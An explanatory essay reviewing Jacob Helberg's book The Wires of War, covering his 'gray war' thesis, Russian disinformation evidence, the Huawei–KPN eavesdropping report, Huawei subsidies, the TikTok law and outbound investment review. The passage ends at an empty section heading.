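# Jacob Helberg's The Wires of War: technology, great-power conflict and its author's later AI policy

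## What does Helberg mean by a "gray war"?

*The Wires of War: Technology and the Global Struggle for Power* is a 2021 book on technology and foreign policy by Jacob Helberg, a former policy adviser at Google who has served as US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs since October 2025. Helberg argues that democracies and autocracies are already fighting a "gray war", a struggle through digital technology that stops short of open military conflict, and that the democracies have been losing ground. He divides the war into a front end (what people see on their screens) and a back end (the phones, chips, cables, satellites and 5G mobile networks behind the internet).

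Avid Reader Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published the 384-page book on 12 October 2021. Judging by NYU's *Student Profile* interview with him just before publication, Helberg had in mind two groups who look at the same problems and reach different conclusions: policymakers in Washington, where the median senator was 63, and technologists in Silicon Valley, where the median Google employee was 31. He said that China had "civil-military fusion" and the United States had "civil-military confusion". The endorsements on Simon & Schuster's page for the book lean towards Washington, coming from Bill Clinton, members of Congress of both parties and foreign-policy writers such as Robert Kagan and Hal Brands.

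### The Google years

Helberg studied international affairs and co-founded GeoQuant, a start-up that forecasts political risk for investors, before he joined Google in 2016. According to *Jacob Helberg*, a short biography from George Washington University, where he took his first degree, he led Google's internal product policy against disinformation and foreign interference until 2020. He wrote the company-wide strategy on foreign interference and helped lead investigations into state-sponsored accounts.

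The book's urgency comes from this period. Axios, in *Book: The hidden U.S.-China technology war*, recounts that Helberg had only recently joined Google when the company learned that a Russian state-backed group was using its accounts to influence American politics. Over three years, he writes, his "dreamy optimism" gave way to "something darker", and he concluded that the gray war was "already here". The public heard about the Russian accounts later. The agency report *Google finds Russian-financed content* (2017) relayed the first details in October 2017. Three weeks later, in *Security and disinformation in the U.S. 2016 election*, Google executives Walker and Salgado (2017) described "only limited activity" on the company's services. Helberg gives the episode more weight and opens his story with it, though his job also covered other investigations.

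At Google, Helberg contributed what he named the Good Neighbor Policy. A Washington Post report, which the Daily Herald carried as *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules for Trump* in May 2024, says the policy used software to detect news sites that misrepresented their ownership or country of origin. Helberg says colleagues jokingly called it JacobCare. He took a more adversarial view than many of them, who believed that technology would make authoritarian countries freer. At the time, Google was reportedly considering a censored version of its app for China.

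Google also had a public rule on this subject. *Google Purges Shady Overseas Sites in Latest Blow to Fake News* (Roberts, 2017) reports that in December 2017 the company barred sites from Google News if they concealed their ownership or country of origin. Neither account says whether the rule grew out of Helberg's policy. Roberts notes that the rule did not affect RT, the Russian state broadcaster, because RT does not hide that it is Russian. A rule against concealment does not restrict governments that act openly, and the same problem arises in Helberg's theory of weapons.

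### The parties, and "a" cold war

In his summary of *The Wires of War* for the Next Big Idea Club, Helberg defines the gray war as a global, "tech-fueled" struggle between American-led democracies and "China-led autocracies". Axios lists the autocracies as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Speaking to NYU, Helberg used a looser definition that leaves out technology, calling the gray war a "systemic global rivalry between democracy and autocracy".

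Both versions sort the sides by how they are governed, which does not always match how they act. Datta's review of the book, *The 'Gray War' combat zone*, published in India's Business Standard in March 2022, lists hostile acts online that include the worm that damaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran, an autocracy, and an Indian group's long campaign to discredit Pakistan in the European Union. It is also unclear how far the autocracies form one side. A Tablet essay on a second cold war calls the Russian, Chinese and Iranian regimes "otherwise quite different" and describes grouping them together as a habit of Western liberal internationalists. "China-led" implies that China directs the others, which a shared hostility to Washington would not establish.

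Helberg sees two large differences between the gray war and the Cold War. First, the economies of today's rivals depend on each other more than at any time since the Second World War, so an open war would ruin everyone. In his account, this has deterred the most powerful states from fighting directly. Second, today's weapons are mostly dual-use technologies, which private companies develop for civilian purposes and governments then use for strategic ends.

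Helberg still uses the phrase "cold war". He asks whether the present is *a* cold war, and is not much interested in whether it is a rerun of *the* Cold War. When Sean Speer of the Canadian outlet The Hub pressed him on the comparison, he cited George Orwell's definition, a "peace that is no peace", and a Spanish writer, Don Juan Manuel, who had described something similar 600 years earlier. On this view, cold wars are a recurring and "fairly normal" type of conflict.

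Treating cold wars as normal lets Helberg answer the common objection that the Soviet Union never made America's telephones. He grants the difference, but it shows only that this cold war is unlike the last one. The answer also weakens his argument, because if cold wars are normal, calling the present conflict one gives no particular reason for alarm and little guidance on what to do. For guidance, Helberg returns to the conflict with the Soviet Union. He told Speer that the allies should act in concert because "that's how the Cold War was won". *Not your grandparents' cold war* (2022), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, draws a different lesson from the dissimilarity and makes the case for meeting China with economic rather than military strategies. Helberg's own remedies are largely economic, so the disagreement may be less about policy than about whether military vocabulary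 helps anyone choose one.

### The usability-destructiveness paradox

To explain why a government would fight with phone networks, Helberg starts from a point made by Hans Morgenthau, a twentieth-century theorist of international relations. A country armed only with high-yield nuclear weapons can threaten another with total destruction but has no other military means of imposing its will. Such weapons may deter an invasion, but they are useless for winning a dispute over fishing rights, for example, because nobody would believe the threat.

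From this Helberg concludes that the more destructive a technology is, the less a rational government can use it, which he calls the "usability-destructiveness paradox". He gives two reasons why civilian technologies such as AI, 5G and drones are more usable. He told Speer that turning them into weapons rarely involves physical destruction or loss of life, so a government gets the strategic benefit of a conflict without the usual losses. In his summary he emphasized that such attacks are often far harder to trace than conventional ones, so the attacker can deny involvement and run less risk of retaliation. He concludes that governments can use these tools every day and therefore do.

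Part of this reasoning predates Helberg. Hal Brands, who later endorsed the book, wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) that nuclear deterrence and economic interdependence both push coercion "down" to a level below open war. Helberg adds an emphasis on civilian technology as the means of coercion.

Datta recalls, without naming a culprit, that India's power grids and stock exchanges came under attack during a border dispute with China. Suppose a government in such a dispute wants to pressure its neighbour. It could fire a missile at a power station, but that would kill people, radar would show where the missile came from, and the neighbour would have to respond. It could instead break into the software that runs the grid and cut off a city's power for an evening. The power would come back on, there would be no blast damage to photograph, and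 investigators might need months to identify the attacker.

The example also exposes a weakness. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2025) asks whether a cyberattack that took down the Texas grid at the height of summer would be an act of war. A long blackout in that heat would kill people. How destructive an attack is depends on the target, the season and the length of the outage at least as much as on the tool, so cyberattacks can't always be ranked below missiles. Drones are even harder to rank that way, since they can carry bombs. If drones are more usable than nuclear weapons, that has to do with their small size and low price, and they can still be very destructive.

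Less destructive weapons also don't always replace more destructive ones. Datta notes that in Georgia and Ukraine, attacks on communications and power grids came before Russian military action. Russia used the first kind of weapon to prepare for the second, although the paradox suggests that governments would choose the usable weapon instead of the destructive one. These cases don't contradict Helberg's narrower claim that great powers avoid fighting each other directly.

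The theory's claim about deniability has held up less well than the rest. Brands gives an early example, in which harsher sanctions on Moscow followed firm evidence that Russian-backed separatists had shot down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine. More recent exposures involve disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) draws on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have all sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files, which run to April 2026, contain plans for a network of imitation reference sites, news outlets and think tanks. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents a study by Clemson University researchers who followed invented stories about Ukraine's president from social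 media into Google searches. The researchers attribute the campaign, known as Storm-1516, to Russia.

The operators therefore continue after being exposed, which weakens one of Helberg's two reasons and supports the other. If governments relied on secrecy, exposure should stop them or at least slow them down. It apparently does not, which suggests that they mind being caught less than he supposed, because no country goes to war over a fake website. The penalty seems to depend on the damage, as it did with MH17. These few cases are all Russian, and the two recent ones concern propaganda, so they provide little evidence about sabotage.

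Brands would also question how well such tactics serve the countries that use them in the long run. China's pressure in the South China Sea pushed its neighbours closer to the United States and helped revive the US alliance with the Philippines, and Russia's actions in Ukraine gave NATO new purpose. He was describing armed proxies and artificial islands more than software, but a government that weaponises its telecoms exports risks the same reaction from its customers.

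### "War" or "competition"

Even if the paradox holds, it explains only why governments prefer certain tools, not whether using them amounts to war. Helberg insists that it does. At Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in California on 30 November 2021, he called the word "competition" a disservice, as Mashayekhi (2021) reported in *'We're talking about a war'*. If Japan and Germany sell more cars than American firms, he said, "it's not the end of the world", but here the survival of democracy was at stake. He used tennis to make the same point to Speer, that a country can accept losing a competition. He also argued that people who will not call it a war will not be willing to absorb the short-term costs, whereas in a war every other priority gives way to winning.

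The first argument is about the stakes, and readers can assess it by asking whether these technologies endanger democracy. The second is about how the word "war" affects people who hear it. It gives a reason for wanting people to believe they are at war, but no evidence that they are. The costs are justified only if the danger is as grave as Helberg thinks, so choosing a name to make people accept those costs assumes what he needs to show.

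In Mashayekhi's account, the other speakers at the conference did not join the argument over terms. Lori Esposito Murray, president of the Committee for Economic Development, said that national security officials in Washington had long been aware of the problem but technology companies had been slow to see it. "The internet has become, and it is, a weapon," she said. Stephen Ward, a cybersecurity investor at Insight Partners, agreed that the fight was unequal, with China and Russia coordinating with companies and sharing information faster than American rules allow. But he was more positive than Helberg about the American response, and thought the United States had "actually done well" under that handicap, while mostly playing defence.

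There is a respectable case for using "war" more broadly. The Center for American Progress, in *War by Other Means*, argues that attacks which leave citizens physically safe can still threaten democracy, because democracies settle disputes through debate, which requires some agreed facts. A dictionary definition can't settle whether the broader use is right, since societies have held several competing theories of what war is, as Zweibelson (2024) points out in *War Becoming Phantasmal*.

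Lukas Milevski, a strategist at Leiden University, criticizes the military literature on the "gray zone", the space between peace and war from which Helberg's term derives. Nadia Schadlow, who defends the concept, had asked how critics would classify China's efforts to sell Europeans network equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. She wrote that this was strategically important and not purely peace. In *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, Milevski (2024) answers that she assumes whatever is strategically important cannot be peaceful. He points out that the United States pressed ASML, a Dutch semiconductor company, not to do business with China, and asks whether that was also an act short of peace. Unless defenders of the concept have some test other than importance, they must accept that the United States wages gray war too.

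Helberg's examples raise the same question. He told Speer that Marriott knew what was happening when it had to fire an employee for liking social media posts, and that workers knew it when their factories closed. The Marriott case is at least coercion by a government, but factory closures have many causes, including the lower wages that Helberg himself mentions. Brands warned in 2016 that "gray zone" cannot mean everything if it is to mean anything, and proposed reserving the term for coercive, aggressive conduct that a state deliberately keeps below the threshold of open war. Much of what Helberg describes would fit that definition, but ordinary commercial success would not count as an attack without separate evidence of intent.

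Milevski's other objection concerns how such a conflict ends. Michael Mazarr, among the most careful of the gray-zone theorists, concedes that victory in it can be "difficult or impossible" to define. Milevski adds that the concept makes the contest zero-sum, which leaves nothing to negotiate. Yet the same theorists regard escalation as too dangerous to risk, so the defender has no way to win. This is a problem for Helberg's talk of short-term costs, because costs that last until victory can be called short-term only if somebody can tell when victory has come. In his interviews with Speer and NYU, he speaks of winning but doesn't describe what would count as having won.

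A frustrated defender may also decide to escalate after all. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes go further than Helberg's other critics in *The Rivalry Peril* (2025), a book listed by the Stimson Center (2025), whose subtitle blames "great-power competition" itself for threatening peace and weakening democracy. Helberg rejects the word "competition" as too mild, but they already consider it too dangerous. Helberg told NYU that the gray war could turn into a hot one, citing Taiwan, as a reason to take the conflict seriously. That risk is equally a reason to be careful with language that makes compromise look like defeat.

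## How is this war fought on the front end and the back end?

On the front end, governments fight over what people see first. Helberg argues in his summary that censorship used to decide whether information was "in or out", and that in the age of newsfeeds it also decides whether it is "up or down". Newsfeeds and search engines rank far more material than anyone will read, and most people stop after the first screen or two. A government that pushes a critical article from fifth place to five-hundredth gets much of the benefit of deleting it. It can also do this on a foreign-owned platform.

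One of the two tactics Helberg names is "firehosing," which means publishing so much on a topic that it drowns out everything else. Suppose a reporter posts a video of police beating protesters and tags it with the name of the town. Within an hour, hundreds of accounts post football scores and patriotic slogans under the same tag, so anyone who looks up the town has to scroll a long way to find the video.

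"Information laundering" moves a story from obscure sources to trusted ones. A government's operators first publish it on a little-known site or through an invented person, which hides the government's role. Their other accounts like and repost it until the platform's software treats it as popular and shows it to strangers, some of whom share it in good faith. If a commentator or politician then repeats it, most of the audience hears it from somebody they trust.

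Helberg calls this a fundamentally new kind of censorship, but China still uses the old kind at home. In John West's summary of Helberg's argument for the Asian Century Institute, Chinese internet companies must still censor Winnie the Pooh, whom users liken to Xi Jinping, and maps that show Taiwan as independent. Ranking matters more abroad, where Beijing and Moscow cannot order content deleted. Search rankings can also mislead people without any government's help. Kirkus Reviews notes in its review of the book that people who suspect immigrants of starting forest fires can search for the two terms together and find many others who share their mistaken belief.

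### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The book's best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organization with close links to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans online. According to the journalist Seth Hettena, each "specialist" had to run six Facebook accounts, publish at least three posts a day, discuss the news in groups twice a day and win 500 subscribers within a month. In June 2014 BuzzFeed described the agency's guidelines for commenting on American news sites, but few people paid attention. Kirkus quotes Helberg's account of election night 2016, when "the trolls in St. Petersburg popped champagne" and took credit for the result.

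Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for signs that the campaign had influenced American voters. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed over eight months, about 1.2 billion posts, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

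An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post on Twitter. But in the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's timeline held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the median respondent had none in any week of that month. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

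Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship with positions on eight policy issues, ideology or how far apart people thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 such outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. Their central estimate for the vote was a 0.18-percentage-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point gain.

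Even an effect at the top of that interval probably would not have decided Wisconsin, a state that Hillary Clinton needed and Trump won by 0.77 points. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so an effect of that size among them would have moved the whole electorate by much less.

The study did not assign posts to users at random, and the researchers could see what appeared in a user's timeline but not what the user read. They also studied only Twitter. Russian content on Facebook, which the company estimated 126 million of its users could have seen over two years, might have had a different effect, and so might the hacking of Democratic emails. The result is evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung the election, but it doesn't show what effect the rest of the operation had.

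It also suggests that one of Helberg's two tactics does not describe 2016 well. Four posts among roughly 145 cannot drown out the others, except perhaps on a narrow topic. His other tactic, laundering, fits better. Most Russian posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and the share arriving by retweet rose to 75–80% by election day. The agency got Americans to distribute its material, but there is no good evidence that the material persuaded them. The Clemson research on Storm-1516 supports a similar reading of more recent operations, since people who look up a story on Google do not necessarily believe it.

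Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Distrust of the 2016 result may have made people more likely to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, exaggerated warnings about Russian trolls help the trolls by adding to that distrust.

### What control of the equipment allows

Helberg considers the back end the more dangerous half of the war. He writes in his summary that controlling the hardware can let a government "access, block, and manipulate any data" that passes over it.

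An ordinary mobile call shows how this could happen. The phone encrypts the call before sending it by radio, but the operator's network decrypts it and passes it through central switches, known as the core. Someone with administrator rights in the core can copy the call, cut it off, or intercept a text message containing a bank login code. The core also connects to the wiretapping system that operators keep for the police.

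End-to-end encryption, which apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use, prevents much of this. The sender's phone scrambles the message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so a spy in the network core cannot read it, and the app detects any alteration. Encryption does not hide who contacts whom, when, or from roughly where, and it cannot stop an operator from cutting the connection. It also fails when the attacker controls the phone, where the message is readable before encryption. Helberg's "any data" is therefore too strong for networks and cables, but closer to the truth for phones.

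### Huawei and KPN

Helberg's example is KPN, formerly the Dutch state telephone company, which had 6.5 million mobile subscribers in 2009. That year it was preparing to hand management of the Chinese equipment in its mobile network to Huawei. KPN wanted to cut costs further, according to DutchNews' *MPs want answers on Huawei’s role in KPN mobile phone network* (2021), and Huawei was cheap. Computer Weekly reports that when KPN's subsidiary Telfort needed a new customer and billing system, Huawei asked for a quarter of what other suppliers wanted. KPN hired the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks of the handover, and Capgemini delivered its report in 2010. The public learned of the report only in April 2021, when the newspaper de Volkskrant described its contents.

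NL Times' *Huawei was able to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile network KPN* (2021) reports that Capgemini had concluded that Huawei's staff could listen to KPN mobile numbers without authorization or limit, including those of Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende, several ministers and Chinese dissidents. Huawei also knew which numbers the Dutch police and intelligence services were tapping. A foreign spy agency might value that list more than the calls, since it would reveal which of its agents the Dutch had found. Encrypting the calls would not have protected the list. The consultants thought their findings damaging enough to threaten KPN's survival.

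Huawei replied that it had never abused its position. KPN acknowledged the report but said it had found no evidence of eavesdropping. In City AM's *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*, it also denied that any supplier "is capable of eavesdropping on KPN clients". Because that denial is in the present tense, it applies more clearly to KPN's network in 2021 than to the finding from 2010.

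The missing logs are a bigger problem for KPN's defence. Huawei staff in the Netherlands and China had access to sensitive parts of the network, and KPN lacked the logs to establish how often they used it, according to The Conversation's *Huawei’s ability to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile users is a wake-up call*. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Huawei was able to monitor all calls* also describes the report as finding that Huawei had entered the core from China. Nobody has shown that Huawei listened to a call, but KPN's failure to find evidence means little if it kept poor records. KPN later gave Huawei contracts for parts of its core 3G and 4G networks, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei could have eavesdropped on Dutch mobile network’s calls, report says*. It may have thought the risk manageable or found the price hard to refuse.

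Helberg leaves all of this out of his summary. He writes that the assessment showed Huawei "can have completely unfettered access" to everything on its network, which generalizes from a finding about one operator in 2010. West's 2025 retelling omits the denials as well.

The KPN case also shows that the risk of eavesdropping depends heavily on who holds the administrator's passwords. A Swedish or American contractor with the same rights could have listened too. For Helberg, Chinese law sets Huawei apart. In a passage copied out by a Goodreads reader, he quotes Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with the state intelligence work". The law lets Beijing compel Huawei to use whatever access it has, which is a good reason for a government to be cautious even without proof of past spying. A 2012 US congressional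 investigation of Huawei and its competitor ZTE rested on similar reasoning, finding a potential for misuse without concluding that any breach had occurred.

### Two numbers: $75 billion and 90 per cent

To explain Huawei's rise, Helberg writes that the CIA estimates Chinese subsidies to the company at $75 billion. Yap (2019), in *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei’s Global Rise*, attributed that figure to a Wall Street Journal review of public records, which put Huawei's access to state support at "as much as $75 billion". Eight months earlier, the Times of London had reported that the CIA accused Huawei of taking money from Chinese state security bodies, according to Radio Farda's *U.S. Intelligence Says Huawei Funded By Chinese State Security* (2019). The CIA reportedly rated its finding as strong but "not iron-cast", according to TechNode's *CIA warning over Huawei* (2019). Helberg seems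 to have merged the CIA's accusation about who paid Huawei with the Journal's total.

"Subsidized" is also too simple a word for the $75 billion. About $46 billion of it was loans, credit lines and other support from state lenders. More than $30 billion of that was credit offered to Huawei's customers, who may never have used much of it. Huawei told Yap that customers had seldom used more than 10% of the largest credit line. Loans also have to be repaid, so their value as a subsidy is only the interest they save. Chinese state banks lent to Huawei's customers at about 3%, roughly half the benchmark rate, so $10 billion of such lending would be worth about $300 million a year. The rest of the $75 billion was up to $25 billion in tax savings, $2 billion in land discounts and $1.6 billion in grants.

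Huawei's grants over five years were 17 times as large as those Nokia reported, and it bought land for its research campus at between a tenth and half of the average local price. That makes it hard to accept the company's statement, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’*, that it had received no "additional or special treatment". In the most telling case in Yap's report, though a small one, China's Export-Import Bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million for a surveillance system in Islamabad on condition that Pakistan choose only Huawei, and the government skipped competitive bidding. Helberg says the subsidies had political as well as commercial motives, and this deal supports him better than the $75 billion does.

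Kirkus also quotes, without giving a source, Helberg's claim that Chinese manufacturers make "a staggering 90 percent of the world's mobile phones". Chinese brands sold far less than 90% of phones in 2021. The figure looks high even for phones assembled in China, because Samsung, then the largest seller of smartphones, had closed its last phone factory there in 2019. It matters to Helberg's argument whether a Chinese company controls a phone's software or the phone is only assembled in China. An iPhone that a Taiwanese contractor assembles in China is a Chinese export, but Apple designs it and controls its software. Assembly in China gives Beijing a way to interrupt supply and perhaps to tamper with a device, whereas a company that also writes the phone's software can read what is on it.

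### Chips and cables

Helberg fears both that chips will be tampered with and that they will run short. One Goodreads reader lists "the Elemental case" among his most startling examples. This is presumably Bloomberg's 2018 story that Chinese agents had planted tiny spying chips on Supermicro server boards, which the video-processing firm Elemental used in its machines. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The story is a useful illustration of what a manufacturer could do, but it is weak evidence that China did it.

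Helberg's warning about shortages is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on secret chips, only on a supplier being able to stop shipping. He recalls a dinner in 2011 at which Barack Obama asked Steve Jobs what it would take to make iPhones in the United States, and Jobs answered, "Those jobs aren't coming back." Helberg thinks the pandemic exposed the danger of accepting that answer. He concludes that "a de-industrialized United States is a disarmed United States", open to coercion by whoever makes its equipment.

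Helberg's summary lists undersea cables and trade routes among the things great powers compete over. China became a major builder of cables from the late 2000s, Lawfare reports, chiefly through HMN Tech, a company spun off from Huawei. The United States has since blocked Chinese-controlled cables from landing on its territory. A cable's builder or owner is well placed to copy the traffic, although encryption protects most of the contents. But a saboteur doesn't need to build or own a cable to cut it, and accidents, volcanic eruptions and sharks cut cables too. Keeping Chinese firms out of the industry would therefore do more against spying than against sabotage.

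### Sovereignty in 2049

In his fourth chapter, "The Future of National Sovereignty Is Tech, Not Troops", Helberg imagines the year 2049, as China prepares to celebrate the centenary of Communist rule. Fei-Fei Wu, a young dissident, publishes an account of how the authorities have treated her and seeks asylum in the US embassy in Beijing. Her posts provoke an outcry. The government seizes more of the popular means of communication and sends protesters to "re-education facilities". Helberg then turns to countries that depend on China economically, where Beijing could use its hold over networks and information to reach beyond its borders.

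Helberg writes in his summary that "wires in the ground" now determine political control, as "boots on the ground" once did. He explains the mechanism with a thought experiment from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. If a hostile government knew the medical history, affairs and corrupt dealings of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, it could blackmail enough of them to get its way without an invasion.

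Blackmail of that kind is plausible, but the story of Fei-Fei Wu does not show that controlling a country's networks can replace having forces there. In the story, the Chinese government can detain protesters because it has police on the spot. In a foreign country it would control the networks but have no police, and officials there could still expel its companies, as several governments have done with Huawei. American history also counts against the stronger claim. Kirkus, in its account of Helberg's book, notes that the United States has largely controlled the internet's expansion and builds most of its storage and transmission infrastructure. If that were enough to govern other countries, Washington would have had a far easier time with them over the past thirty years. Control of infrastructure gives a government leverage, but the amount depends on how quickly the other side can replace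 the equipment.

### AI in the 2021 book

AI plays a supporting part in this war. Helberg expects it to strengthen the front end, according to Publishers Weekly, because together with mass data collection and "deepfakes" (realistic fake videos or recordings), it could make campaigns like the one in 2016 more disruptive and harder to spot. His usability-destructiveness paradox also covers AI, along with other civilian technologies. The danger he described in 2021 came from governments using AI against one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive tasks, does not come up in the summary, the chapter titles or the reviews in Publishers Weekly and Kirkus, nor does the possibility of people losing control over AI.

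Producing propaganda has become far cheaper since then. By 2026 AI models can write fluent posts in the voice of any invented citizen for almost nothing, while the Internet Research Agency needed a four-storey office building to do the same work. Yet Jukes's *'Engineering Human Souls'* describes leaked Russian documents that still involve paid influencers and fake citizens, along with "cognitive strikes" meant to inflame tensions in Europe. These methods may persist partly because a shortage of posts was never the agency's main problem. Its posts reached millions of timelines and apparently changed few minds, and more posts like them would not obviously do better. AI that tailored its arguments to each reader might, and the evidence from 2016 cannot rule that out.

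## What did the book propose, and how was it judged?

Helberg sets out most of his remedies in the sixth chapter, "Winning the Gray War". Axios lists proposals for a democratic "techno-bloc", "cyber sanctions" against technology that hostile governments control, and federal vetting of what American companies do abroad. The Kirkus review adds a "Western 5G alternative", much more technical aid to developing countries and an overhaul of science and engineering education. In the seventh chapter, "A Sputnik Moment", Helberg calls for re-industrializing the free world, according to a reader's blog summary.

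### The techno-bloc

A techno-bloc is a group of states that share trade rules, suppliers and standards for technology. Helberg thinks China is already assembling one. In West's summary of his argument, China supplies networks and surveillance cameras to countries, especially in Africa, that use the cameras to control their own people. Helberg proposes that the United States respond with a bloc of democracies that buy from one another and keep authoritarian suppliers out of their networks. A Chinese threat to withhold parts would then matter less, because each member could buy from the others.

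It is hard to say which countries would belong. India is a democracy with a disputed Chinese border, but Datta points to the Pegasus spyware and to laws that let the Indian government requisition private data. India would qualify more easily if the test were rivalry with China than if it were respect for privacy. Before discussing Helberg, a review of his book in the March–April 2023 issue of the Indian journal Strategic Analysis notes that other big and middle powers also want advanced technology and acquire it partly through transfers from abroad. Such a country may get better terms by buying from both blocs than by joining either.

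By June 2024 Helberg had relaxed the requirement for joining the bloc. In Aleph's *Jacob Helberg on the China Doomsday Scenario, the Dangers of Wokeism* (2024), a podcast interview with the venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg, he criticized the "puritanical" habit of working only with democracies and named Saudi Arabia as a partner worth keeping despite its "terrible human rights record". He may well be right that a bloc needs money and customers more than purity. But a bloc that includes Saudi Arabia is an alliance against China, and its members can't all be defending democracy, which is what Helberg said in 2021 the gray war was being fought for.

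A bloc also needs equipment to sell. European firms already made 5G networks in 2021, but they couldn't match Huawei's price. The economist Noah Smith writes in *Three more books about the technology wars*, on his blog Noahpinion, that network effects are so strong that the lowest bidder usually ends up supplying everything. An open design called Open RAN would let an operator buy parts from different firms, so a Western specialist could win some of the work without underbidding Huawei on all of it. Smith adds that the design was still technically challenging in 2023.

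Aid helps the buying country pay for a network. China made its loan on the condition that Pakistan choose Huawei, so a better Western product would have made little difference there, but a Western loan might have. Smith expects China to keep running networks abroad even at a loss, so the aid would have to continue for as long as China is willing to pay.

The education proposal would take longest. Helberg writes that "twenty-first-century education is a continuum" and wants a single body to support Americans' skills throughout their careers. The "Sputnik moment" refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science teaching. The moon landing came twelve years later. Immigration would supply engineers sooner, and West worries that hostility to migrants will undermine Silicon Valley. Helberg told Eisenberg that the United States needed tighter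 borders to keep out Chinese spies.

### Cyber sanctions and the TikTok law

Cyber sanctions would restrict access to platforms and technologies that a hostile government controls. According to Axios, their purposes are to punish bad behaviour and to protect national security, which require different designs. A punishment has to end when the behaviour does, or the other government has no reason to change, while a protective ban should last as long as the hostile government controls the platform or technology, even if its behaviour improves.

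Helberg told NYU that under the protective kind, Washington would adopt the principle that the Chinese Communist Party may not control critical digital infrastructure "in whole or in part". Executive agencies would decide case by case whether a company had violated it, and the company could challenge the decision in court. He thought this would spare start-ups, because any company that threatened national security would almost by definition be large.

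TikTok became Helberg's main target. Publishers Weekly reports that he accuses the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, of helping to repress the Uyghurs, and that he cites researchers who think the app collects an "abnormal" amount of data. He also notes that TikTok videos could improve facial recognition of non-Asians, though no one has caught the company doing this.

Helberg then lobbied for a law, and by March 2024 he had spoken to over 100 members of Congress, according to The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024). He sat on the US-China Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, while also advising the chief executive of Palantir, a defence contractor. Bill Hartung of the Quincy Institute called this "a clear conflict-of-interest", since Palantir could profit from worse relations with China. Other experts told The Intercept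 that they saw no legal bar to his serving. His commission biography began with the Palantir job, but the job was not mentioned at a February 2024 hearing where he called TikTok "likely the most extensive intelligence operation" by a foreign power against the United States. He had published his opinion of TikTok before he joined Palantir, so the job doesn't explain it, but it does give readers a reason to want evidence for such a large claim. The Intercept describes the threat as "entirely hypothetical".

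President Biden signed the law in April 2024. It gave ByteDance until January 2025 to sell TikTok, or American app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. Helberg linked the law to the cyber sanctions in his book, and it does resemble them. The law names TikTok and also lets the president designate other large apps that a foreign adversary controls. But Donald Trump had tried to ban TikTok by executive order in August 2020, more than a year before the book came out. Helberg's lobbying is more likely to have influenced the law than his book is.

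Helberg answered the objection that a ban restricts speech by arguing that the government has often restricted commerce for national security. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it instead assumed that the law burdened speech, but found the government's concern about Americans' data strong enough to justify it.

Helberg was less successful in predicting what would follow. He told Eisenberg that "the law is the law" and that it almost didn't matter who was president. Trump, whom he was supporting, took office the day after the deadline and repeatedly postponed enforcement. Helberg had also proposed a test of Beijing's motives, saying it would allow a sale if it wanted money and choose a ban if it wanted influence. Neither happened. In January 2026 ByteDance handed TikTok's American business to a joint venture with Oracle and other investors, kept just under 20% and licensed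 the new company its recommendation algorithm, which Helberg had compared to a car's engine.

Helberg had once been more doubtful about forced sales. In *The Geopolitics of the Great U.S.-China Tech Decoupling*, an episode of the podcast The Realignment, he argued that a sale like the one Washington imposed on the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr would not remove the danger from TikTok. After the 2026 settlement, that warning seems sounder than his later enthusiasm for forced sales.

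### Outbound review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign purchases of American companies. It can stop a Chinese firm from buying an American chip designer, but in 2021 no equivalent body could stop an American fund from financing a rival designer in Shanghai. Helberg wanted similar oversight of American investment abroad. He later argued on The Realignment that American investors should not fund China's technology industry, especially in AI.

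The United States has adopted a narrower version. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. Investors check their own deals against the rules, whereas CFIUS examines individual transactions. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law, extended it to more technologies and countries, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new regulations. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

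This idea also predates the book. Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn introduced a bill to create an outbound review committee in May 2021. Helberg's proposal is broader than the current rules because it covers what American companies do abroad as well as what they invest in. It could cover a research partnership in Beijing, for example, but officials would then have to examine many routine business decisions.

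### "De-industrialization is disarmament"

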